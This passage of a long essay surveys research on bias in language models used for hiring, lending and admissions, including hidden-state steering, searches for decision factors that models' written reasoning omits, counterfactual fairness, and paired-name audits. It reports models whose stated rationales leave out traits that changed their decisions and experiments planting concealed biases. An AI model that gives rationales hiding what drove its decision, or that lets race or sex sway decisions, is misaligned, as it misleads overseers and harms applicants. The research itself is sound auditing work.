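They applied this to 32 approved applications with white names. Setting α to 40 in a group of middle layers turned almost all the approvals into rejections. The same change had little effect in the late layers, where the difference was largest. But when they applied the difference from a late layer at a middle one, an α of only 10 reversed every approval. So the late layers still held information that could affect the decision, and the model seems to have built up a signal connected with race while learning to disregard it. The difference from the late layer was also much longer, which makes the smaller multiplier less surprising.

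A check repeated the procedure with pairs of white names and pairs of Black names. These differences were smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, so changing the name alone does not explain the result. The check is incomplete because a smaller difference also has a weaker effect on the decision.

Two other models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also approved the groups about equally while the internal difference grew. However, adding the signal mainly reversed Qwen's decisions about applicants with Black names, and it made Llama's output incoherent.

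### Encoding a trait and using it

The mortgage study shows that Gemma's hidden states contain a direction, linked to race, in which a large enough push changes the decision. In the middle layers, the average difference was about 1% of the size of the hidden states, so multiplying it by 40 produced a push of about 40% of their size, larger than any applicant's name would produce. The study does not show that race changed any real decision, and the equal approval rates are good evidence that it didn't, at least with that prompt.

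Inferring a trait is not discrimination. A recruiter can notice that an applicant is a woman and still judge her fairly, and a model may need the same information to write "she" in a letter. The study matters because a model may be used in conditions that nobody has tested. If the model is fair because it doesn't use information it still encodes, an auditor can't assume that the information will stay unused when the prompt or the file changes.

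Hidden states are also hard to inspect directly. Tripathy and Buckmann used a tool that breaks them into features, many of which people can interpret, and found none that corresponded to race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the tool may be too coarse to isolate it.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* that gender bias remains embedded in a model's hidden states, but their evidence is weak. They trained small programs to read the hidden states and predict whether the model would give a stereotyped answer about gender, the opposite answer, or neither. The predictions were mostly accurate. However, a model computes its answers from its hidden states, so those states should predict its answers whether or not it is biased.

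Each of these studies therefore supplies only part of the evidence on premise 2. Hofmann and Kearney and their colleagues found that models' answers changed, but they did not examine the models' internal processing. Tripathy and Buckmann did, and found a signal, but in a model whose answers did not change.

### A search for factors the reasoning leaves out

Changing the application and watching the answer is a more direct test of use. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated it and added a check on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They looked for factors that change decisions but that the reasoning rarely cites. They call these biases, meaning only that the shift is systematic, whether or not it is unfair. The procedure works as follows:

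1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and lists factors that might sway a biased reader. It sees none of the decisions.
2. Another model rewrites applications in two versions, one with more of the factor and one with less. For gender, this can mean changing "he" to "she". A third model discards factors whose rewrites changed too much else.
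3. The model under test decides the original applications. If it cites a factor as a ground for more than 30% of these decisions, the search drops that factor.
4. The model decides both versions of 20 applications from each group, and the number doubles in each later round.
5. Where the two decisions differ, a checker reads both chains of thought. The search drops the factor if more than 30% of these flipped pairs cite it. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.
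6. A statistical test compares the flips in each direction. Testing stops early if the evidence is already strong or has almost no chance of becoming so.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and its decision changes between the two versions in 90 of them, 60 in favour of the version with the factor and 30 against. The effect is 3 percentage points. If the factor made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, which usually counts as strong evidence. But testing 90 factors will produce a few impressive results by luck, so the procedure divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. The threshold becomes just under 0.06%, and this factor would not pass.

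Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. They found 52 effects with an average size of 3.4 points. The table gives one example of each main kind of effect.

| Favoured version | Model and task | Gain in acceptance rate | Flipped pairs that cited the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
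| Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Female | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. US discrimination law also protects men and white people, so these effects can still be harmful.

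The preference for Spanish may also reflect an inferred trait, since the job required only English. In a smaller follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German made little difference. This suggests that the models were responding more to implied ethnicity than to language skill, but none of the follow-up results passed the strict threshold.

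In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, describing the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan and called the same figure a "strong income level". Both explanations sound sensible, and neither mentions ethnicity.

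A single pair like this is weak evidence, because the models' answers vary from run to run and some pairs flip by chance. Chance flips also complicate the last column of the table, since there is no reason for a model's reasoning to cite a factor that made no difference. Between 5% and 20% of pairs flipped. If 20% flipped and ethnicity had a net effect of 6 points, chance would account for the other 14 points, and a model that cited ethnicity in exactly the pairs where it changed the answer would cite it in about 30% of flipped pairs. The measured 1.7% is far below that. For minority religion, the same calculation gives about 18%, against a measured 12.4%, so the reasoning may have left out less than the table suggests. When a factor's effect is small, even a model that cited it every time it changed the answer could fall below the 30% cut-off and appear to be leaving it out.

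### Guarding against false alarms

The strict threshold is the main protection against false positives. The check on rewrites, which removed 42% of the proposed factors, also guards against them. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. In 40 trials, they told the model to favour one kind of applicant and conceal the preference. The search found 34 of these biases and identified the direction correctly each time. In another 40 trials, they told the model to state its bias openly, and the search correctly set all 40 biases aside.

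That is a good result, but the planted biases were probably much stronger than 3 points, because the orders were to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other. These trials also don't show how often the search reports a factor that has no effect. In five repeats of the loan test on a smaller Gemma model, the search found a gender effect every time and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. It never found opposite effects in different runs, which is somewhat reassuring.

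In one check, they took nine factors from the hiring task, rewrote the résumés three times and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B. Four were factors that the search had reported before, such as gender and race, and their effects averaged about 1.6 points. The other five, including willingness to relocate and a professional email address, averaged about 2 points. All nine effects were positive, which raises the possibility, which they don't pursue, that adding almost anything to a résumé helps slightly. That can't explain the gender results as a whole, because several models also favoured women when the rewrite added signs that the applicant was male. But an effect of 2 points from a protected trait may be no larger than the effect of mentioning a willingness to relocate.

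The search can also miss factors, because it tests only those that the first model generates. It can't detect reasoning that cites a proxy, such as an activity popular with one group, in place of the trait.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

*Biases in the Blind Spot* concerns biased decisions whose stated reasoning shows no bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly bias in a model's reasoning correlates with bias in its answers. They gave five small models questions about people from different groups, such as which of two people had committed a crime. Some questions contained the answer, and others did not give enough information, so the correct response was to say so. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each chain of thought was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6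 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.56.

Rajwal and colleagues take this to mean that a model's biased answers don't always come from biased reasoning, "unlike human beings". But they didn't test any people, and Hellman's example of Jack, who is biased without knowing it, suggests that people can show the same mismatch between reasoning and answers.

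The figure also understates the connection, because every wrong answer was counted as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and 100 of its chains of thought are biased. Even if every biased chain led to a wrong answer, the correlation would be only 0.51. A correlation below 0.6 is therefore possible even when biased reasoning always leads to a wrong answer, if many other wrong answers follow reasoning with no visible bias.

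A model's written reasoning does affect its answer, even though it may leave out something that mattered. In another of their experiments, inserting biased reasoning into the prompt made the models do worse, and inserting unbiased reasoning generally made them do better.

Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove bias either. Pearman and colleagues asked models questions about gender where the correct answer was always that it could not be determined from the text. Step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 64% to 95% on one set of questions, but lowered Qwen2.5 32B's from 78% to 69% on another. Some chains of thought were logically sound but still ended in a biased answer.

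### A rationale as evidence against its user

A model's rationale can still give a rejected applicant good evidence against the person who acted on it, even if it is a poor account of how the model reached its answer. ChatGPT's reasons became such evidence in the humanities grant case once Fox had adopted them. The same would be true of a report written by a person. If the head of human resources at Staub's hospital had fired him after reading a memo that said "fire him because he is a reservist," a court would want to know why she acted on it, and would care much less whether the memo gave its writer's real motive.

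Rationales that don't name the trait can also be useful, because they may reveal uneven treatment, which counts as evidence of pretext. The janitor's two rationales are an unusually clear example, because the model treated the same income as a sign of fraud in one and as a strength in the other. A real applicant won't have an exact match in the files, but a large employer may have saved thousands of rationales, and a lawyer could look for people with similar records whom the model described differently.

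Like the reason the warehouse manager copied from her model, this evidence does not prove intent by itself. It is stronger against a manager who read the rationales and saw the pattern than against one who never opened them.

An inaccurate rationale can also be unfair to the model's user, because a model may mention a trait that had no effect on its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, often did this. For one factor related to race, its reasoning cited race in 67.5% of ordinary decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes added that the applicant's background was irrelevant. An employer who used Grok would have many references to race on file, which alone would not show whether race had changed any decision. The disclaimers would not show this either, because a model can call a trait irrelevant and still respond to it.

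### When the rationale does not mention the trait

A rationale that omits a trait is weak or strong evidence that the trait had no effect, depending on how often the model cites the trait when it does have one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that ethnicity affected a rejection. If the model cites ethnicity in 2% of the decisions it affects, and never otherwise, a rationale that doesn't mention it lowers the chance only to 49.5%. By contrast, when Arcuschin and colleagues varied the quality of applicants' English in the hiring task, acceptance changed by 21.5 points and the reasoning cited English quality 79% of the time. At that rate, an omission would lower the chance from 50% to about 17%. Gemma's reasoning almost never mentioned the same factor in loan decisions, so a rate measured on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

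A file of rationales is better evidence than a single one, but it is still weak. Suppose ethnicity changed 60 of 1,000 decisions, and the rationale for each of those 60 had a 2% chance of mentioning it. There would be a 30% chance that none of the 1,000 rationales mentioned ethnicity. If an employer produced such a file as proof of fairness, an auditor who had put the probability that ethnicity affected the decisions at 50% would lower it only to about 23%.

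A rationale that doesn't mention ethnicity doesn't count against the employer on its own, because a model that ignores ethnicity would also produce rationales that don't mention it. The omission helps the applicant once a test has shown that ethnicity changes the model's decisions, because the rationales are then incomplete and the employer can no longer offer them as a full explanation. Even then, the omission doesn't show that anyone meant to hide the role of ethnicity. The model may have left it out because of how its developers trained it, and the employer may have learned of the effect only from the applicant's expert.

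## Counterfactual fairness and the meaning of a changed trait

An expert who testifies that ethnicity changed a model's decision has to say what the model would have decided if the applicant had belonged to another ethnic group. Courts ask a similar question. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Title VII case in which the Supreme Court said to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But a woman who had been born a man would have had a different first name, and perhaps a different school, career and hobbies, so someone has to decide which of those to change along with her sex.

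### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, took an answer from causal modelling, which uses equations to describe how each fact about a person depends on others. By their definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes changing too. In symbols:

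P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected trait, X is everything else on the person's file, and Ŷ is the decision. U is the set of background factors that neither the trait nor anything else on the file causes. A←a′ means setting the trait to a′ and letting its effects follow. Both sides of the equation describe the same person, whose actual trait is a and whose actual file is x. The equation must hold for every possible decision y and every other value a′ the trait could take.

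Working out the right-hand side takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the person's background factors from their file, or how likely each possibility is.
2. Action: set the trait to its other value.
3. Prediction: keep the background factors fixed, recompute everything that depends on the trait, and then recompute the decision.

### One applicant and three questions

Suppose the warehouse manager scores applicants by taking their years of night work and subtracting their years of career break. She hires anyone who scores at least 2. In this invented town, two equations describe how sex affects an applicant's record:

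career break = 2 × A + U₁

night work = 4 − 2 × A + U₂

A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, while U₁ and U₂ represent everything else that matters, such as illness or a need for money. Dana is a woman with a three-year break and three years of night work, so she scores 0 and the manager rejects her. Her file implies that U₁ and U₂ are both 1. As a man, she would have had a one-year break and five years of night work.

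Changing only the label on Dana's form from "female" to "male" leaves her score at 0. The rule doesn't use sex, so it passes this test for every applicant. Some legal language fits this test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in a 2019 Phenomenal World essay, the court asked how the employer would have treated someone of another race if "everything else had been the same".

If everything that sex caused also changes, Dana scores 5 − 1 = 4 and gets the job. The rule therefore isn't counterfactually fair. It passed the label test only because it uses proxies that are affected by sex, rather than sex itself.

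The manager might object that women's longer breaks reflect an unfair division of childcare, whereas night work is a free choice. Path-specific fairness allows for this by changing only the effects that someone judges unfair. Dana's break shrinks to one year, her night work stays at three, and she scores 2, which is just enough, so the rule fails this test as well.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the path-specific version with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but that the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. If an applicant's department is a free choice, its effect on admission is acceptable, and the test looks only for effects of sex through other paths. Someone who thinks schools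 steer girls away from mathematics would consider the department's effect unfair, and we can't settle that disagreement using the equations.

The table gives Dana's score under four rules. A rule passes a test, for her, if the score matches the one she actually gets.

| Rule | Actual score | Only the label changes | All effects of sex change | Only the career break changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
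| Night work minus break | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Night work alone | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Night work minus break, plus 4 for women | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Night work minus break, plus 2 for women | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Only the rule that uses sex, by adding four points for women, meets Kusner and colleagues' full definition here, because those points exactly cancel the effect of sex on the other two numbers. They prove a similar result for a car insurance example in which people of one race prefer red cars and so do aggressive drivers, but only aggression causes accidents. An insurer who prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race. An insurer who uses both colour and race can work out how much of the preference comes from aggression, and in a linear model the resulting price is counterfactually fair.

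Adding points for women explicitly classifies applicants by sex, so a manager who satisfied the definition this way could face a claim of disparate treatment from the men she rejected. She could avoid this risk by using only facts that sex doesn't affect, but Kusner and colleagues concede that in many problems there are few or no such facts.

### The cost in accuracy

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on records of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race, sex and a student's unobserved knowledge all affected university grades, entrance scores and first-year law grades. They estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from that alone. The prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 when they used all the available information.

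That is a fairly small loss, but the principle behind it is contentious. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, imagines a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score does not penalise the owner for that prejudice, but the risk of default remains. Silva, who helped write the original definition, acknowledges that approving the loan may not help the owner, and suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure.

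### Whether the definition reduces to equal selection rates

Demographic parity, in its simplest form, requires an organisation to select the same share of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this standard is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness. If so, an auditor could compare the share of each group selected instead of working with equations.

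Half of their argument holds in simple cases. A counterfactually fair decision depends only on background factors, so if men and women have the same mix of those, equal shares of each will be selected. In the warehouse, the rule with four extra points for women simplifies to 4 + U₂ − U₁, which has no term for sex. Silva accepts this but points out that it doesn't extend to path-specific fairness. The rule with two extra points passes the test for career breaks, yet women still score two points lower than men on average.

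The other half is that anyone can turn a rule with equal selection rates into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter do this by treating the rule's output as the background factor, and they describe the resulting causal model as trivial. Silva replies that labeling a number computed from someone's file as a cause doesn't make it a cause of anything in that person's life.

Suppose men's career breaks last zero or two years, women's last two or four, and each length is equally common within each sex. An employer hires everyone with the shorter break for their sex, so it hires half the men and half the women. If being a woman adds two years to any given person's break, the rule is counterfactually fair. A woman with a two-year break would have had none as a man, and the employer would have hired her either way.

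But the same records fit a world in which being a woman adds four years to some people's breaks and nothing to others'. In that world, if the woman with a two-year break had been a man, she would still have had a two-year break, and the employer would have rejected her. If the woman with a four-year break had been a man, she would have had no break, and the employer would have hired her. Half the women gain from their sex and half lose, even though the selection rates are equal. No data can show which world is real, because nobody applies both as a woman and as a man. Silva makes the point more generally, using bell-shaped distributions and an unknown correlation between a person's result and the one they would have had in the other group.

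Silva is right that equal rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness. But Rosenblatt and Witter's construction shows that a company free to write its own causal model can get a rule with equal rates through the test. Kusner and colleagues had themselves said that such a model's equations generally can't be falsified, even with experiments. Rosenblatt and Witter also found that methods giving each group similar predictions could put the same 40 Black men in very different orders, which matters a great deal to the men near the cut-off.

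### Swapping identity words

A causal model of a résumé would need an equation for almost every phrase, so researchers who test text often change only the words that name a group. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) defines counterfactual token fairness, which requires a program's score for a text to stay within a chosen margin when someone swaps one identity word for another. The paper applies this test to programs that rate how toxic internet comments are. One program gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

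This corresponds to changing the label on Dana's form. It works well for short, simple sentences but can fail on others. "Christians go to church" needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple". Some words also have several meanings, so a program that replaces "straight" with "gay" will turn "she drove straight home" into nonsense.

A swap can also produce a sensible sentence that deserves a different score. For example, changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They trained a program to give similar scores whichever identity word appeared, then looked at 83 toxic comments that the original program had caught but the new one missed. For 27 of them, one of the researchers judged that the swapped version deserved a different score.

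Job applications raise the same difficulty. If an auditor changes "captains a women's rugby team" to "captains a men's rugby team" but leaves a woman's name at the top, the new version describes a much rarer achievement. A model that prefers the new version may be responding to that rarity.

A program can also pass the test without making better judgments. When Garg and colleagues replaced every listed identity word with the same neutral marker, the sentences about gay and straight people both scored 61% for toxicity, so the program now rated a harmless remark about straight people as toxic. For words outside the list, training reduced the average gap only from 0.091 to 0.076 at best.

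### Versions for language models

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) applies the idea while a language model is writing. The method gives the model two copies of a prompt, one with the sensitive words masked. At each step it blends the model's scores for each possible next word under the two prompts, and normally allows only words that are likely enough under both. If the original prompt makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the masked one makes "yes" four times as likely as "no", an equal blend makes "yes" twice as likely as "no".

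Fayyazi and colleagues mask words instead of swapping them because a swap would introduce another identity. Their method reduced standard measures of bias by 30% to 55% across six models, but they say it does not detect all implicit bias. Masking "female" would leave Dana's career break in both copies unless someone had marked it as a proxy.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to the full definition. It has a generative model write the counterfactual version of each input, on the assumption that language models have learned enough about cause and effect to predict what else would change. The quality of the counterfactuals depends on that assumption. A model that rewrote Dana as a man might add years of night work because it had learned how sex affects careers or because it had learned a stereotype, and an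 auditor would have trouble telling which.

Randomness in a language model's answers is a further complication. Kusner and colleagues' definition requires only that the probabilities match. A model that accepts Dana 60% of the time under either label meets the definition, but an auditor who runs each version once will see different answers 48% of the time. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that would require the same answer every time, but decided against it, partly because it is unclear whether independent random variation is itself unfair.

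Dana may still want to know what the model would have said to her on that particular occasion. Answering that requires holding the model's random choices fixed, as well as her background. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a method that infers how the meaning of the model's action would have changed, then finds an action with that meaning. It avoids working word by word because the random choice of each word is made without regard to meaning.

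### Race and sex as switches

In Dana's equations, changing her sex changes her career and leaves her otherwise the same person. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects treating race this way. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social status that slavery, segregation and immigration law built up over centuries, and that skin colour and names are only signs of it. On this account, race shapes how people interpret everything else about someone, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same résumé are not identical people who differ in one respect. This objection is separate from the practical one that nobody can really change a person's race.

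Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turn this into an argument about the equations in causal models. These models assume modularity, which means that a researcher can alter one causal link and leave the rest unchanged. In their example, a diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility, but those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. If every Catholic went to a Saturday synagogue service instead of Mass, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

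They think the same is true of sex. The association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so if women and men applied to mathematics departments equally, being a woman would mean something different. How Berkeley would treat women in that world may be weak evidence of whether it actually discriminates.

They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be wrong in the particular way sex discrimination is, because earlobes don't affect anyone's standing elsewhere in life. If sex were just a bodily trait with separable effects, rejecting women would be no worse than rejecting people with attached earlobes. Sex discrimination is serious because of the social patterns that the equations remove as "effects" of sex.

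If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a penalty for career breaks may be based on sex itself and not merely on a proxy for it, since many people regard raising children as part of a woman's role. They add that showing the penalty is wrongful would still take a separate moral argument.

Defenders of causal models have partial answers. Silva rejects the argument that race is too complex for any aspect of it to be a cause, calling it a "zombie," but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a subtler argument. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Someone still has to choose those changes, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the more general point that the definition of counterfactual fairness can't be applied until someone decides which counterfactual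 worlds to consider.

### Changing what the model perceives

A more modest reply is that a test needs to change only the trait as the decision-maker perceives it. A new name on a résumé changes what a reader is likely to believe about the applicant's race without changing the race itself. Garg and colleagues similarly defend word swaps as changes to a text, not to a person.

The reply suits language models particularly well because a model's only information about the applicant is the text. Tschantz explains that an auditor who sets all of a model's inputs can observe their effect on the output directly, without needing a theory of how society produced those inputs.

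However, a reader perceives more than a label. Mossé and colleagues point out that if an auditor makes a Black applicant white but keeps the name Jamal or a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and the degree mean something different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, question whether an effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment. The reply also doesn't solve Dana's problem, since the manager's original rule would pass an audit however convincingly the auditor changed her name and sex on the form.

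Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a more general description of many specific facts. They compare it to a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. In the same way, race causes a rejection if changing some of the facts that make up a person's race would change the decision.

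An auditor who uses this approach has to decide which facts count as part of a trait and write them down, so that other people can dispute the list. If the list for sex includes career breaks, the manager's rule discriminates by sex directly; otherwise, it uses a proxy. Anyone who tests a language model makes a similar choice when deciding which lines of a résumé to rewrite, and two auditors who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

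## What paired tests of language models have found

Most auditors of language models change just the applicant's name, though some also change a pronoun or a stated race. This method doesn't resolve the dispute over what race and sex consist of, but it makes testing thousands of files practical. The results bear on premise 3 of the laundering argument, that the available tests may miss a model's reliance on a protected trait.

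### From job advertisements to prompts

Social scientists have run paired tests on people for at least fifty years. In the best-known one, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the gap within the same employer was 1.6 percentage points.

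A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so experiments on employers compare averages over many of them and reveal little about any single decision. A language model retains nothing between separate requests, so it can judge both versions of the same file. The auditor sends the file with a fixed prompt and a name that strongly signals one group, then repeats this with a name that signals another group. The auditor uses several names per group because any one name may also suggest an age or a social class.

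The measured gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates, and it comes entirely from pairs that split, meaning that the model accepted one version and rejected the other. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs, and 1,396 of them split. The white name won 953 of these and the Black name 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Chance alone would almost never produce a split as uneven as 953 to 443, and the true gap, allowing for the margin of error, is between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

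Some pairs split by chance, so the number of split pairs does not by itself measure bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical model acted differently in 8.7% of identical reruns. A finding that 9% of pairs split is therefore very weak evidence of bias, unless the splits mostly favor one group.

### How many pairs a two-point gap needs

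Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of pairs she needs is roughly

pairs = 7.84 × s / g²

where s is the share of pairs that split, g is the gap, and 7.84 follows from the two error rates she chose. If 5.8% of pairs split, as they did for GPT-3.5, she needs 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 pairs. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, estimated a cost of about $10 per 1,000 judgments by GPT-4.1, at which price this test would cost about $23.

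The auditor needs more pairs to test a less stable model. If the model gives the two applications different decisions in 20% of pairs, she needs about 3,900 pairs. If she sent different applications to each group instead of matched pairs, and the model accepted about half of them, she would need about 9,800 applications per group.

Detecting a gap of 0.4 points takes 25 times as many pairs as detecting a gap of two points, or more than 28,000 at GPT-3.5's rate of splitting pairs. The formula treats every pair as independent, so an auditor who reuses a few résumés under many names needs even more.

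A test that is too small can make a biased model look fair. With 200 pairs, an employer would miss a two-point gap about four times in five, and could then truthfully report finding no significant difference.

### Whom the models favour

In an early audit of this kind, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and had eight models score them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination,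 or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

Gao and colleagues used shorter files and many more of them. They based their pairs on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked fourteen models whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no. Only GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Nine later models favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although the two smallest of those gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

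Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training caused it. Only one of the models they tested predates 2024, so the evidence for a trend is weak. The evidence is stronger that recent models don't simply copy the preference for white names that researchers found in human recruiters.

In Rozado's experiments, the models favored women when selection meant a promotion or a loan. When it meant a layoff, an eviction or blame for a failed project, they picked the man 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. Most models showed no significant preference by ethnicity. A slight tendency to pass over white candidates disappeared when Rozado deleted the line stating ethnicity, even though the names remained.

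In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female ones.

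The versions differed in more than the name. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the matching man was "technical" and a "technical lead". Those jobs might reasonably pay differently. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and four of the models, and paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the female name, title and pronouns with the male wording. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

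Some of the largest gaps were in mortgage decisions and disadvantaged Black applicants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US loan applications, gave each one three different credit scores, and labelled the applicant Black or white. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants, and the interest rates it recommended were 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. All eight models in the study, which date from 2023 and 2024, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

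Lenders are not allowed to use race in these decisions, so a test without the race label is closer to real lending. When only the name signalled race, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. When only the city signalled race, the interest gap was 0.06 and the approval gap was not significant.

In the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, dialect revealed more bias than racial labels did, as one might expect, since developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. In the mortgage tests, however, labels revealed more bias than names. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found both patterns in one model. Working with the Dutch employment agency UWV, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 kinds of request, from visas to business loans. Their estimates imply that calling a 65-year-old man African American instead of European American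 raised GPT-4o's chance of approving a typical English request by about three percentage points, while using a name to suggest the same difference raised it by less than two. For a Moroccan background, the label made almost no difference and the name added about two points.

### One model in five audits

All five audits that included GPT-3.5 and varied race in hiring, lending or public services found some effect, but its direction differed between audits.

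| What GPT-3.5 had to do | Sex it favoured | Race it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Score teaching applications | Women | Minorities |
| Recommend a mortgage rate | Not tested on this model | White |
| Approve or refuse 70 kinds of request | Women | African American |
| Say yes or no to a phone interview | Men | White |
| Estimate a salary | Men | Varied between groups |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the audits may not have used the same one. The audits also differed in the task, the length of the files, the signal of race and the form of the answer, so the table can't show which difference mattered. It does show that a verdict on GPT-3.5 means little without the details of how the model was tested.

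### Testing the test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to isolate the effect of the answer format. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If this pattern were general, it would explain much of the disagreement between audits. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four together.

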